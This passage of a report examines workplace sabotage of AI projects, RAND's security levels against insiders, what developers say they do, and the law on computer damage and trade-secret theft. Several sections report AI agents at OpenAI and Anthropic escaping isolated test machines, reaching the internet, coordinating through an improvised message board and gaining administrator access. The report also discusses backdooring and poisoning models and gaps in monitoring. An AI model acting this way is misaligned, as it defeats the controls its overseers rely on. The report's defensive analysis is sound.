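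TELUS Health's *TELUS Mental Health Index* (2026) for Canada doesn't report on sabotage. In February and March, TELUS Health asked 3,000 people whether their employer encouraged AI, how often they used it and whether it helped. Forty per cent said their employer encouraged it. Of those who used AI, 56 per cent said it made them more efficient and 3 per cent said it made them less efficient. MacLennan may have had data from another country, but until TELUS Health publishes a figure on sabotage, his remark adds little to Writer's survey.

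WalkMe, an SAP subsidiary that sells tools for getting staff to use new software, surveyed 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries. Fortune (2026) reported in April that 54 per cent of surveyed workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the previous 30 days and done the work by hand. This could mean doing just one task without AI. The figure measures avoidance, and a person may avoid a tool simply because it is slow or makes mistakes.

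People also exaggerate their use of AI. In WalkMe's August survey of 2,037 working Americans, 28.3 per cent admitted pretending to know about AI in a meeting, down from 45.2 per cent a year earlier, according to Fortune (2026). Answers about AI depend partly on what people think their employer wants to hear, so surveys without records of actual use are likely to be imprecise.

### Does resistance explain poor returns?

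Gartner (2025) said in December 2025 that when AI doesn't pay off, the underlying problem is often that executives rushed to introduce it without considering the effects on staff. Executives often blame resistant staff instead, which Gartner said was wrong. It reported that 65 per cent of employees were excited about using AI at work. In its July 2025 survey of 2,986 employees, 37 per cent did not use AI that was available to them because their co-workers weren't using it.

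These figures show that people can leave a tool unused without being hostile to it. They don't fully prove Gartner's claim, because an unused tool earns nothing whatever the reason. The executives' answers in Writer's survey are better evidence for Gartner's view than Gartner's own. Three-quarters of the executives said their AI strategy was "more for show" than real guidance, and 39 per cent had no formal plan for earning revenue from AI, so those companies can't blame their staff for failing to carry one out.

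According to People Matters, Gartner warned in a later report that companies could fail to recover half of their AI investments by 2028 if resistance undermined their projects. This is compatible with the earlier statement, though it seems to contradict it, because the earlier statement concerns the cause of existing failures and the warning is a conditional forecast. Resistance may also result from introducing AI too quickly, in which case it is one way that bad management loses money.

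The fear of replacement has some basis too, because companies can cut jobs to pay for AI that can't yet do the work. Gartner (2026) attributed only 1 per cent of layoffs in the first half of 2025 to AI making employees more productive. But in a later Gartner survey, reported in ITPro's *Workforce cuts risk undermining AI investments*, 54 per cent of businesses with annual revenue of at least $250 million planned to fund AI through cost-cutting and reductions in sales and administrative staff.

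### Injustice and sabotage

Psychologists studied workplace sabotage long before generative AI and found that a sense of injustice is one of its main causes. They distinguish unfair outcomes, such as low pay, from unfair procedures and disrespectful treatment. In *Sabotage in the Workplace* (2002), Ambrose, Seabright and Schminke analysed first-person accounts of sabotage collected for a book and found that injustice was the most common cause. People who felt disrespected were more likely to want revenge, while those who thought an outcome was unfair were more likely to try to restore fairness. Sabotage was more severe when several kinds of injustice occurred together.

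People who volunteer stories for a book on sabotage aren't typical employees, and they may prefer to remember themselves as victims. In *Retaliation in the Workplace*, Skarlicki and Folger (1997) avoided part of this problem by asking workers at a manufacturing plant about their colleagues' behaviour. Unfair pay was associated with retaliation only when employees also thought that the procedures were unfair and that their managers treated them badly.

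An experiment published by the psychologist Jerald Greenberg in 1990 gives stronger evidence about cause and effect. A manufacturer temporarily cut pay by 15 per cent at two plants. Managers at one explained the reasons at length and expressed regret, while those at the other said little. Employee theft rose at both plants, but much more at the second, and fell again when normal pay returned. At a third plant, where pay stayed the same, theft hardly changed. The experiment covered only three plants, and stealing tools isn't the same as spoiling data, but the result suggests that how employers announce bad news affects how much harm follows.

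If this research applies to AI, employees are most likely to turn to sabotage when they expect to lose their jobs, had no say in the decision and think their managers are lying about it. Fear of losing a job is less likely to lead to sabotage on its own. The research doesn't explain every case. ByteDance said Tian resented the way his team shared its resources, but the Beijing prosecutors concluded that Wang simply wanted disk space.

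### Spoiling the data meant to replace them

Some employers ask staff to document how they do their jobs so that an AI agent can do the same work. In April 2026 MIT Technology Review reported on Colleague Skill, a project that turned a colleague's messages and documents into instructions for an agent that would imitate that person. Its creator meant it as a joke, but it spread rapidly among Chinese technology workers because some said their bosses were already asking them to document their work for this purpose.

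Chinese workers call this "distilling" a person, a term borrowed from the copying of AI models. A product manager in Beijing responded by publishing an "anti-distillation" tool. An employee gives it the document their employer has requested, and it rewrites the document in vague, professional language, leaving out the useful details. The employee can choose how much to remove, depending on how closely the boss is likely to read it.

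An accounts clerk might know that one supplier always sends its invoices twice and that the second copy has the correct tax number. A useful manual would include this. A manual deliberately rewritten to be vague might instead contain the instruction to "verify supplier documentation in line with established procedures", which is correct but useless to an AI agent. An employer would struggle to prove sabotage, because busy people also write vague manuals unintentionally. The employer could test whether the manual is useful by asking someone from another team to process ten invoices with it.

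An employee who secretly removes the useful parts of the manual and hands over the rest as complete is committing sabotage, while one who openly declines to write it is only refusing. The sabotage is mild because it deliberately degrades the employer's data but leaves existing systems intact. The tool attracted a great deal of attention online, which suggests anger, but nobody has shown how many people used it at work or whether it made any company's agent worse.

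People who aren't employees have tried something similar. In May 2024, after the programming site Stack Overflow agreed to supply its content to OpenAI, some contributors deleted or defaced their own answers. The site suspended some of the accounts and restored the answers from earlier versions it had kept, so the protest did little lasting harm to the data.

Workers can also spoil training data unintentionally. In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked paid online workers to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that between 33 and 46 per cent had used a language model. A developer who wanted human writing would have received a model's writing from those workers. They were presumably trying to earn more per hour, so poor data from low-paid workers is weak evidence of sabotage.

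### How employers respond

In Writer's survey, 60 per cent of executives planned to lay off employees who couldn't or wouldn't use AI, and 77 per cent said that people who refused to become proficient wouldn't be considered for promotion. Only 27 per cent of employees thought they could lose their job for refusing, according to EMARKETER. Many could therefore be dismissed without having known that refusing put their job at risk.

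The evidence that dismissal works is mostly anecdotal. Eric Vaughan, chief executive of the US software company IgniteTech, told Fortune in 2025 that he had replaced nearly 80 per cent of his staff after many of them resisted his AI plans, some through sabotage. He said he would do it again but didn't recommend it to others. IgniteTech remained profitable, but nobody knows how it would have done if it had kept its staff. Dismissing a proven saboteur is easy to justify, but threatening everyone who is slow to learn gives a much larger group a grievance while they still have access to the company's systems.

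Writer also reports that heavy AI users were about three times as likely as slow adopters to have received both a promotion and a pay rise in the past year. This doesn't show that using AI led to the promotions or pay rises. Gartner found that 73 per cent of highly productive AI users were managers or executives, who tend to have more freedom to choose their tasks and tools.

Monitoring has produced mixed results. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) found that theft fell by about 22 per cent and revenue rose at 392 US restaurants after they installed software to flag suspicious transactions. But Thiel and colleagues found in *Stripped of Agency* (2022) that employees who knew their employer was monitoring them were more likely to cheat, apparently because they felt less responsible for their conduct. The effect was weaker among people who thought their employer treated them fairly.

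The difference may lie in what the employer monitors. The restaurant software looked for specific dishonest acts, much as a company might record who changes a performance metric. If a company instead counts how often each person opens the AI assistant, staff can easily fake the count. If more than a quarter of American workers admit pretending to know about AI in meetings, some will surely ask a chatbot pointless questions to meet a quota.

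Training is better suited to careless use than to the other problems. An employee may not know that a free chatbot can keep the text they enter, and they can learn this in a short course. In Writer's 2025 survey, 49 per cent said employees were left to work out generative AI on their own. But Gartner's 2026 survey found that standard technical training doesn't improve employees' feelings about AI or build trust. Training is also unlikely to stop people from using forbidden tools that work better than the approved ones. Charles Radclyffe, a software company founder interviewed by ITPro, advises employers to treat such use as a sign that the approved tool is poor or the incentives are wrong.

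Consulting employees has the best evidence for reducing resistance, though much of it is old. In 1948 Coch and French described an experiment at a pyjama factory in Virginia that regularly changed how its employees worked. In a group that managers only told about a change, 17 per cent quit within 40 days and output stayed low. In groups where all the workers helped to design the new job, output soon passed its previous level and nobody quit. But a similar experiment at a Norwegian shoe factory, published in 1960, found no gain in output.

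Recent figures on AI use are consistent with consultation helping, but don't prove that it does. People Matters reports that Gartner found AI use up to 24 per cent higher among employees who understood their future role and felt confident of their value, but those employees may have had safer jobs to begin with. Consultation also has to be honest. A manager who asks for opinions after deciding to cut 40 jobs is likely to make employees feel more unfairly treated. A frank explanation and help finding other work would be better.

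### Where protected protest ends

Employees who object to AI can often protest lawfully, depending on how they do it. In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together over their pay or working conditions, whether or not they belong to a union. This usually covers staff who jointly petition against an AI tool, but not a person who refuses to use it only because they dislike it. The Act doesn't cover managers, supervisors or independent contractors, and many of the people who label data for AI companies are contractors.

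US labour law protects strikes more than partial refusals to work. An employer may hire permanent replacements for people who strike over pay or conditions, but can't dismiss the strikers for striking. Employees who stay at work and draw their wages while refusing some tasks generally lose protection, because the law treats this as a partial strike. A team that agreed to do everything except use the AI assistant would therefore take a bigger legal risk than one that walked out.

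A union can win its members a contractual right to refuse to use AI. After a strike of nearly five months in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won an agreement that bars film and television companies from requiring its members to use AI when they write. Most US employees have no such agreement, since only about 6 per cent of private-sector workers belong to a union.

A union can be liable for some losses caused by a strike, even if the strike is lawful. In *Glacier Northwest v. Teamsters* (2023), the US Supreme Court considered a strike by concrete drivers in Washington state. The company said the union called the strike after drivers had loaded wet concrete, which hardens if it stays in a truck. At least 16 drivers returned with loaded trucks, and some left without telling anyone. The company saved the trucks but lost the concrete, and sued the union for destroying it.

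The Court ruled by eight votes to one that federal labour law didn't block the lawsuit at that stage. It accepted that workers may strike even if perishable goods spoil, but said they must take reasonable precautions to protect their employer's property from foreseeable and imminent danger. According to the company's account, which the Court had to assume was true, the drivers had done the opposite, because they came to work, which led the company to prepare the concrete, and then abandoned it. The Court didn't decide whether the union owed damages. Justice Jackson dissented, arguing that the labour board should have considered the dispute first.

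The same reasoning could apply to engineers who operate a large training run. If they save a checkpoint and tell managers which machines need attention before walking out, they have taken obvious precautions, and the delay is an ordinary result of a strike. If they start an expensive run planning to abandon it when doing so will make it fail, they look more like the drivers in the company's account. The ruling doesn't settle whether wasted processor time counts as damaged property. Engineers who corrupt the data or delete the checkpoint have no protection, even if their complaint is just, and may also be prosecuted for a computer crime.

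German employees can influence an AI system before their employer introduces it. In a workplace with an elected works council, the employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor staff, which includes most software that records who uses it. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Since 2021, the council has also had the right to hire an expert at the employer's expense when it has to assess an AI system.

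This right has limits. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts. The court found that the company couldn't monitor staff through those accounts because it couldn't see their records. German works councils can't call strikes, and an employee who secretly spoils data can still be dismissed. But a council can delay a system while it negotiates what the employer will record and how managers may use it. A non-union employer in the United States usually has no duty to consult anyone.

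## Security against insiders and intruders

A company can rarely tell in advance which employee will steal or damage a model, and an intruder with a stolen password looks like an employee. Most of the useful defences therefore limit what any one account can do, whoever is using it. RAND arranged these defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker it defined.

### RAND's five levels

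Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main measures added | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access lists, basic encryption, two-step login, software updates within about two weeks | Ordinary commercial products |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, physical login keys, outside security tests | Ordinary good practice |
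| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | A few central copies, software that makes copying hard, two-person authorisation, an insider-risk programme | Available, but many research tools need changing |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encrypted processing | Partly available in 2024 |
| SL5 | A leading state's top-priority operations | Complete isolation or special sealed devices, no one alone with the system | Not achievable in 2024 |

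RAND offers the levels as a rough guide for security teams and doesn't certify anyone against them. The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for preventing sabotage by staff. A company at SL2 may have good defences against hackers and almost none against its own employees, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level.

RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts only if it would hold after all the others had failed. If an attacker had a one in five chance of getting through each layer, two layers would let through one attack in 25 and four would let through one in 625. But if one administrator can switch off all four layers, an attacker who takes over that administrator's account can get past them all.

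Companies can buy or build nearly everything in SL1 and SL2 today. SL3 also relies mostly on existing technology, but researchers would have to change how they work, because popular software for debugging models and studying their internals needs full access to the weights. SL4 may require a different data centre layout, and RAND suspected that standard cloud services couldn't provide it.

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. The hardest part is protecting a model that customers use over the internet. RAND's proposal builds on the hardware security module, a sealed device in which banks and other organisations keep secret keys. A version for AI would hold the weights and run the model, and would be able to send out answers but not the weights. RAND knew of no such device. Its designers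 would have to work out how to let many chips share weights during training without exposing them, and how to stop someone from reconstructing the weights from a very large number of answers. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out detailed requirements in 2026, but it doesn't show that anybody has met them.

The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. However, some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's best effort. The top two levels are therefore informed guesses about what would be enough.

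### The main controls and how they fail

Every copy of the weights gives a thief another chance. If each copy had an independent 2 per cent chance of theft in a year, a company with 20 copies would have a 33 per cent chance of losing at least one, compared with 6 per cent for a company with three. At SL3 the weights stay in a few centrally managed places, and researchers can't make extra copies. This restriction fails if an old checkpoint remains on a forgotten server, so the company has to keep searching for stray copies. It is also hard to apply to a popular model, which has to run on many machines at once. The company still needs a protected backup.

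Restricting access reduces the number of people who could misuse those copies. At SL3, RAND would let no more than 20 people copy the weights, 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 run their own code on them with a limit on the output. Everyone else would use software that returns only the model's answers. The company has to design that software carefully, because an engineer can copy the whole model by repeatedly calling a function that returns a single weight.

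Limits on each person also have to add up to a safe total. RAND suggests allowing researchers 1 GB of output a month each, on perhaps 50 accounts. At that rate, one researcher would need more than five years to steal a 1 TB model compressed sixteenfold, but an intruder who took over all 50 accounts would need only 38 days. RAND also suggests a combined limit of 1 per cent of the weights' size per year, under which the same intruder would need more than six years.

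The experts disagreed strongly about how far to cut access. Some said the weights can't be secure unless only a few dozen people have access to them, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Restricting access does little to protect against the people who still have it, as Lianjia found with its database administrator.

Two-person authorisation closes some of that gap. Under Anthropic's version, an employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. This stops a thief with one stolen account or a single dishonest employee, but not two dishonest employees or an intruder who controls two accounts. At SL4, RAND adds a wait of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that guards the weights can take effect, so that an intruder can't propose and approve it overnight.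 Busy staff may still approve a colleague's request without reading it, and anyone who can use an emergency override or reach the files directly can avoid the rule.

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a processor has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing does this inside a protected part of the hardware, which creates the key, never releases it, and runs only code that the company has checked and signed. A server administrator or a cloud provider's employee then can't simply read the weights from memory. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step, although in mid-2024 they considered the versions for AI chips too immature for commercial use.

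Confidential computing can fail if an insider gets harmful code approved or an attacker gets physical access to the machine. RAND noted that confidential computing on AI chips didn't protect against physical attacks. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory to extract secret keys from protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. A data centre that uses confidential computing still needs guards and locked rooms.

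An isolated network has no connection to the internet, so a remote intruder can't reach the weights or send them out. Staff have to carry data in and out, which gives an attacker another route. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, reached machines in a plant whose network was isolated. According to press reports that RAND cites, the attackers set up front companies to get a mechanic into the plant with the program on a USB drive.

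Small exceptions to isolation can defeat it even when no spy is involved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how its agents got out of test machines that had no internet access. The machines could reach an internal store of software packages, which could connect to the internet to download more. The agents made the store send requests on their behalf.

Unalterable logs rarely stop a theft, but they deter people who expect investigators to identify them. At SL2, entries can be added to the log but not changed. At SL4, the records travel over a one-way link to a separate network, so an administrator with full control of the main system can't edit them. A saboteur may still be able to stop a machine from sending records, so an alarm should go off if they suddenly stop arriving. Someone also has to pass on what the log shows. In late May 2026, one team at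 OpenAI noticed agents using an improvised message board and gaining forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know about the message board.

Outside testers can find mistakes that a company's own staff have stopped noticing. At SL3, RAND recommends giving an expert team the system's design, its code and an employee's login, so the team can test what an insider could do. At SL4, the testers also start inside the protected system and try to get data out. A test covers only what the company permits, and only the system as it is at the time. If a system has ten serious flaws and each test has a 30 per cent chance of finding each flaw, three or four will remain on average after three tests, even if the company fixes everything the testers find.

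### Insider-risk programmes

An insider-risk programme is meant to identify potential threats before anyone acts. At SL3, RAND recommends background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights or other sensitive systems. A check can reveal a conviction or a false qualification, but it can't predict that someone with a clean record will later resent the company. Some spies also pass repeated checks, as Ana Montes did while spying for Cuba from inside US intelligence for well over a decade. She and Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, were both Americans, so a company that focuses on its foreign staff can miss a spy and offend many honest people.

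Colleagues may notice warning signs that software can't, such as talk of revenge or sudden unexplained wealth. RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that, in almost 40 per cent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This is a good reason to make reporting easy. But the figure covers only convicted people, so it doesn't show how many innocent employees behave the same way, for example during a divorce.

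Employees also need to know how recruiters work. A foreign agent can hide who they work for and choose a story that suits the employee. In RAND's example, an employee wants AI development to slow down, and a recruiter could persuade them that a leak would help. The first request may be a small favour or a paid trial of a new product. Once the employee has broken a rule, the recruiter can threaten to expose them. Promising leniency to employees who report this promptly would weaken the threat.

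Grievances are easy to neglect because most never lead to sabotage. A clear rule for sharing processors and someone outside the team to hear complaints would have been useful, though they might not have stopped Tian at ByteDance or Han at Lianjia. Whoever hears complaints shouldn't pass them to the people who calculate risk scores, or staff will stop complaining. RAND also advises telling employees when to go outside the company, for instance to the FBI if they suspect a senior official.

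### False alarms and other costs

Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, and five of them will try to steal or damage something this year. Its monitoring software flags 80 per cent of the guilty employees and 2 per cent of the innocent ones. That means it flags four guilty employees and about 100 innocent ones, so only one flagged employee in 26 is guilty. If each inquiry takes 20 hours, investigating them all takes about 2,080 hours a year, roughly one person's full-time job.

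A second check on the 104 flagged employees, equally accurate and independent of the first, would again flag about three guilty people and two innocent ones. Real checks are seldom independent, though, because someone who works through the night to finish a project may look suspicious to both. The company could instead monitor only the 100 people with access to the weights, and would then wrongly flag about two people a year. If people with access are as honest as everyone else, each flagged person would be no more likely to be guilty than before, but investigators would have time to examine each case. In either system, a first alert justifies a discreet look at the records but not a suspension.

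Monitoring has drawbacks even when it raises no alarm. Software that reads private messages may catch a plot, but it will also reveal illnesses, union activity and complaints about managers. Staff who feel watched may also become less honest, as Thiel and colleagues found. Logs of who requests the weights, how much data leaves and who changes security code intrude much less on private life and are more closely connected to theft and sabotage.

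Approvals also slow down research. If 100 researchers each wait half an hour for permission twice a week, the company loses up to 100 hours a week, or the work of two and a half people. RAND's experts argued most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would reduce productivity and collaboration. Two-person authorisation is probably worth 100 hours a week for a leading unreleased model, since a theft can't be undone, but reading everyone's messages is much harder to justify.

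### What developers say they do

Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution, before it had decided whether the model needed them. Anthropic said they included more than 100 security controls. Besides two-person authorisation, it had introduced preliminary limits on outbound data, stopped unapproved programs from running on staff computers and required more review of changes to sensitive code. About 5.2 per cent of its employees worked on security or related tasks, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent it had expected to need.

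Despite the similar names, ASL-3 is narrower than RAND's SL3. RAND includes disgruntled employees among the attackers SL3 should stop, and several of its measures apply to people with authorised access to the weights. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy, also from May 2025, distinguished "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process weights, from "sophisticated" insiders, who have access or can request temporary access. ASL-3 covered only basic insiders. Anthropic therefore did not claim to be secure against the employees best placed to steal the weights, although two-person authorisation makes theft harder for them too. It said it would keep improving its defences against them.

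Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, combines a public list of goals with regular risk reports and some external review. The list, the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, covers sabotage and manipulation of models as well as theft, the focus of ASL-3. According to GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic said that missing its goals would "reflect poorly" on it. One goal was to start "moonshot" research projects on security. By 2 April Anthropic had started them and replaced the goal with more detailed ones. Starting a project is easy to verify, but it doesn't show that the weights are any safer.

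Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, recommends RAND's SL2 for models that could seriously help with weapons or cyberattacks, and SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations don't show how well Google protects its current models.

OpenAI's changes after July 2026 mainly concern its own agents. OpenAI said it was running untrusted code in more isolated test machines, disconnecting more of its research systems from the internet and tightening access to weights. It now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when they use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). For the most severe alerts, staff should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI had earlier deactivated and encrypted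 the research model mainly responsible for the break-in (OpenAI, 2026). It also paused some training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company had improved that monitoring using what it learned from the investigation, so the claim doesn't show how well the monitoring would catch an unfamiliar attack. OpenAI also doesn't disclose in the announcement how many employees can access the weights or whether a second person must approve their access, so the announcement is little help in comparing its protection against human insiders with Anthropic's.

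Nearly all of these claims come from the companies themselves. Anthropic holds security certificates such as ISO 27001, which involve outside auditors, and says that earlier outside audits led to important suggestions for improving its ASL-3 plans. A certificate is evidence that a company manages security systematically, but it shows little about whether the company could protect its weights from a determined attack. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its understanding of the July incident, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research separately investigated the models' behaviour. None of these checks publicly tested whether an insider could take the weights.

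Outsiders have some reason to want such a test. According to a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, the first of several incidents at Anthropic happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a wrong setting in an outside supplier's test system, which let models reach the internet and enter real computer systems. A security commentator's article, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), mentions another problem that Anthropic had disclosed, an eleven-month gap in a filter related to chemical and biological risks. Neither problem exposed the weights, but both involved a protection that Anthropic wrongly thought was working.

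### Why know-how is harder to protect

A rival may want a developer's knowledge of how to make models, including its training methods and design choices, more than it wants the current model. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026), Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues extended RAND's approach to cover this knowledge. They identified 44 ways of obtaining it and proposed five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker.

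A company's secret methods are valuable because they save computing. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a year's worth of improvements needs about 35 per cent as much computing as one without them. Researchers published many of those improvements, so stealing one company's secrets would usually save less than this.

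A company can keep a weight file on a few guarded servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and employees' memories. An engineer could explain in two sentences which change to training worked and which expensive one failed. An egress limit can't prevent that, and the company can't make the listener forget it. The engineer may not mean to leak anything. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought attackers at every level could easily exploit people and careless working practices.

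The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means telling people only what their work requires. Suppose a company has 60 researchers and three important improvements to protect. If it divides the researchers into three groups of 20 and tells each group about one improvement, a careless researcher can leak only one. But whoever combines the improvements in the finished model still has to know all three. The groups may also repeat each other's failures or miss chances to solve each other's problems.

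ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal classification of information, an insider-risk programme and divided networks. At ISL4 and ISL5, staff might have to work in shielded rooms, undergo government-style vetting and accept limits on travel, remote work and communication. Some of this may be impossible without government help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each company to decide which insights to protect at these levels. A company could reasonably choose SL4 for its weights but only ISL2 for its methods, because strict storage rules mainly burden the people who handle the weights, while strict secrecy about methods burdens everyone who might improve them.

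### AI agents as insiders

Like an employee, an AI agent inside a company can have login credentials, access to code and permission to start jobs. Pistillo and colleagues' argument for treating such agents as possible insiders looks stronger after July 2026. Following the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Narrow permissions and logs that can't be altered are as useful against agents as they are against people.

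Two-person authorisation is less reliable if one of the two is a model. Anthropic said in 2025 that Claude was helping to review routine code changes. If Claude also wrote the code, the reviewer may share the writer's weaknesses, so a person should approve any change to a security system.

The comparison with employees has limits. An agent has no salary to lose, and the prospect of prison is unlikely to deter it. A fault in one copy of a model is probably present in every other copy, whereas a dishonest employee's colleagues are mostly honest. An agent's behaviour can also change sharply with its set-up. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to attack computer systems during one evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt. A company can test an agent thousands of times, read its written reasoning and shut it down immediately,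 which it can't do with a person. Before July 2026, OpenAI monitored the reasoning of many of its models, but not in the evaluations that led to the break-in.

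## Criminal, civil and regulatory law

An employee who deletes a model usually has a valid login, so a law against breaking into computers may not cover the deletion. The United States, the United Kingdom and China all make damage a separate offence. Theft of weights falls mainly under trade-secret law. Newer laws in Europe, California and New York require the largest developers to protect their models and report serious incidents.

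### Allowed to log in, but not to cause damage

The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has separate offences for obtaining information and causing damage. The information offence applies to anyone who obtains information by accessing a computer without authorisation, or who "exceeds authorized access" to obtain it. For years, prosecutors argued that "exceeds authorized access" covered employees who used their access for a forbidden purpose.

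The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. He broke his department's rules, but his job entitled him to use the database, so the Court ruled six to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access. A person exceeds authorised access only by getting into files, folders or databases that are off limits to them.

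The ruling matters most for theft. An engineer whose job includes reading a model's weights probably doesn't commit this offence by copying them for a rival, but a colleague who gets into a closed folder to copy the same file does. The Court left open whether a written rule is enough to make a folder off limits, or whether there must be a technical barrier such as a password. Wang's deletion in Beijing would have raised that question in the United States, because the notices said his department was losing the old cluster but his login still worked.

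A US prosecutor could have avoided the problem by charging him with damage. A person commits that offence if they send a program or command and thereby intentionally cause damage without authorisation. Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. The prosecution must prove that the person had no permission to cause the damage, whether or not they had permission to log in, and *Van Buren* didn't change this.

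In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), a federal appeals court rejected an obvious defence to a charge of insider sabotage, that deleting files was part of the defendant's job. Michael Thomas, who ran computer systems for a Texas software company, had deleted more than 600 files and disabled backups before he left. The court upheld his conviction because the company had never permitted him to do this damage.

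A first offence of intentional damage carries a maximum sentence of ten years if it causes losses of at least $5,000 in a year or certain other harms. Actual sentences are often much shorter. A San Francisco judge sentenced Miklos Daniel Brody, a cloud engineer, to 24 months for obtaining information, causing damage and making false statements, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office (2023). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Dublin Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Federal Prison* describes another former employee, who admitted three counts of damaging his old employer's computers.

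In the UK, an offence under section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 also carries up to ten years in prison. The prosecution must prove that the person knew they were acting without authorisation, and that they intended to impair a program or the reliability of data or were reckless about doing so. Authorisation has to cover the particular act. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent about five million emails to a company that had dismissed him. A lower court thought the company had consented, since a mail server exists to receive mail. The High Court disagreed, because consent to receive email does not cover messages sent to disrupt the server.

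The British offence is wider than the main American one because it covers recklessness. An engineer who knew he had no permission to delete a folder, and realised that colleagues might still need it, could be convicted even if he hoped they didn't.

Article 286 of China's Criminal Law requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant deleted, altered or added data in breach of state rules, with serious consequences. Guidance issued in 2011 by the country's highest court and prosecuting body sets the threshold for serious consequences at losses of 10,000 yuan, including the cost of restoring data. Losses of 50,000 yuan or more count as "especially serious" consequences, which carry a minimum sentence of five years. Wang's employer lost 204,000 yuan, which helps explain why he was sentenced to five years and ten months. He might have received a much shorter sentence in California. Prosecutors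 argued that he had damaged the data structure used to train the company's models, according to 星岛头条. The offence requires intent, so his claim that he thought the files were abandoned could have cleared him if the court had believed it.

These laws fit deletion better than corruption, although the British reference to the "reliability" of data and the American reference to integrity both suit poisoned training sets well. In China, two of the highest court's guiding cases reached different results. In one, officials in Xi'an had blocked an air-pollution monitor with cotton to lower its readings, and the court treated the distorted data as damage to the system. In the other, hackers had planted gambling advertisements on servers that otherwise kept working, and the court called this a different offence, illegally controlling a computer system. Backdooring a model that still answers ordinary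 questions correctly could be treated as either offence.

Somebody who puts faulty code on their own website for AI companies to collect is even harder to prosecute, because the company's own program fetches the code. No court is known to have ruled on this kind of poisoning. Prosecutors would also find it hard to prove intent in cases like the February 2025 change to Grok's prompt, which xAI described as a misguided attempt to help.

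### The Ding case

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 contains two offences that cover the theft of AI secrets. Theft of trade secrets requires the thief to intend to benefit someone other than the owner, and to intend or know that the theft will harm the owner. Economic espionage requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one. The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows how much harder economic espionage is to prove.

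Google hired Ding in 2019 to help develop its supercomputing data centres. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied material from internal documents into the notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* puts the total at 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* refers to more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets, so most of the pages were presumably not part of the charges. Some reports mention 500 files, a figure Business Today traces to an earlier stage of the case.

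Ding took designs for infrastructure, and neither the charges nor the verdict concerned model weights. The files described Google's specialised AI chips, the networking cards that connect its machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. They didn't contain a model, but they would have helped somebody build a computer for training large ones.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company, Rongshu, and founded another, Zhisuan. He told investors that he could copy and modify Google's technology. According to Mint, prosecutors also alleged that an intern used Ding's identification card at Google while Ding was in China, to make him appear to be at work. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, Ding downloaded the files to his own computer.

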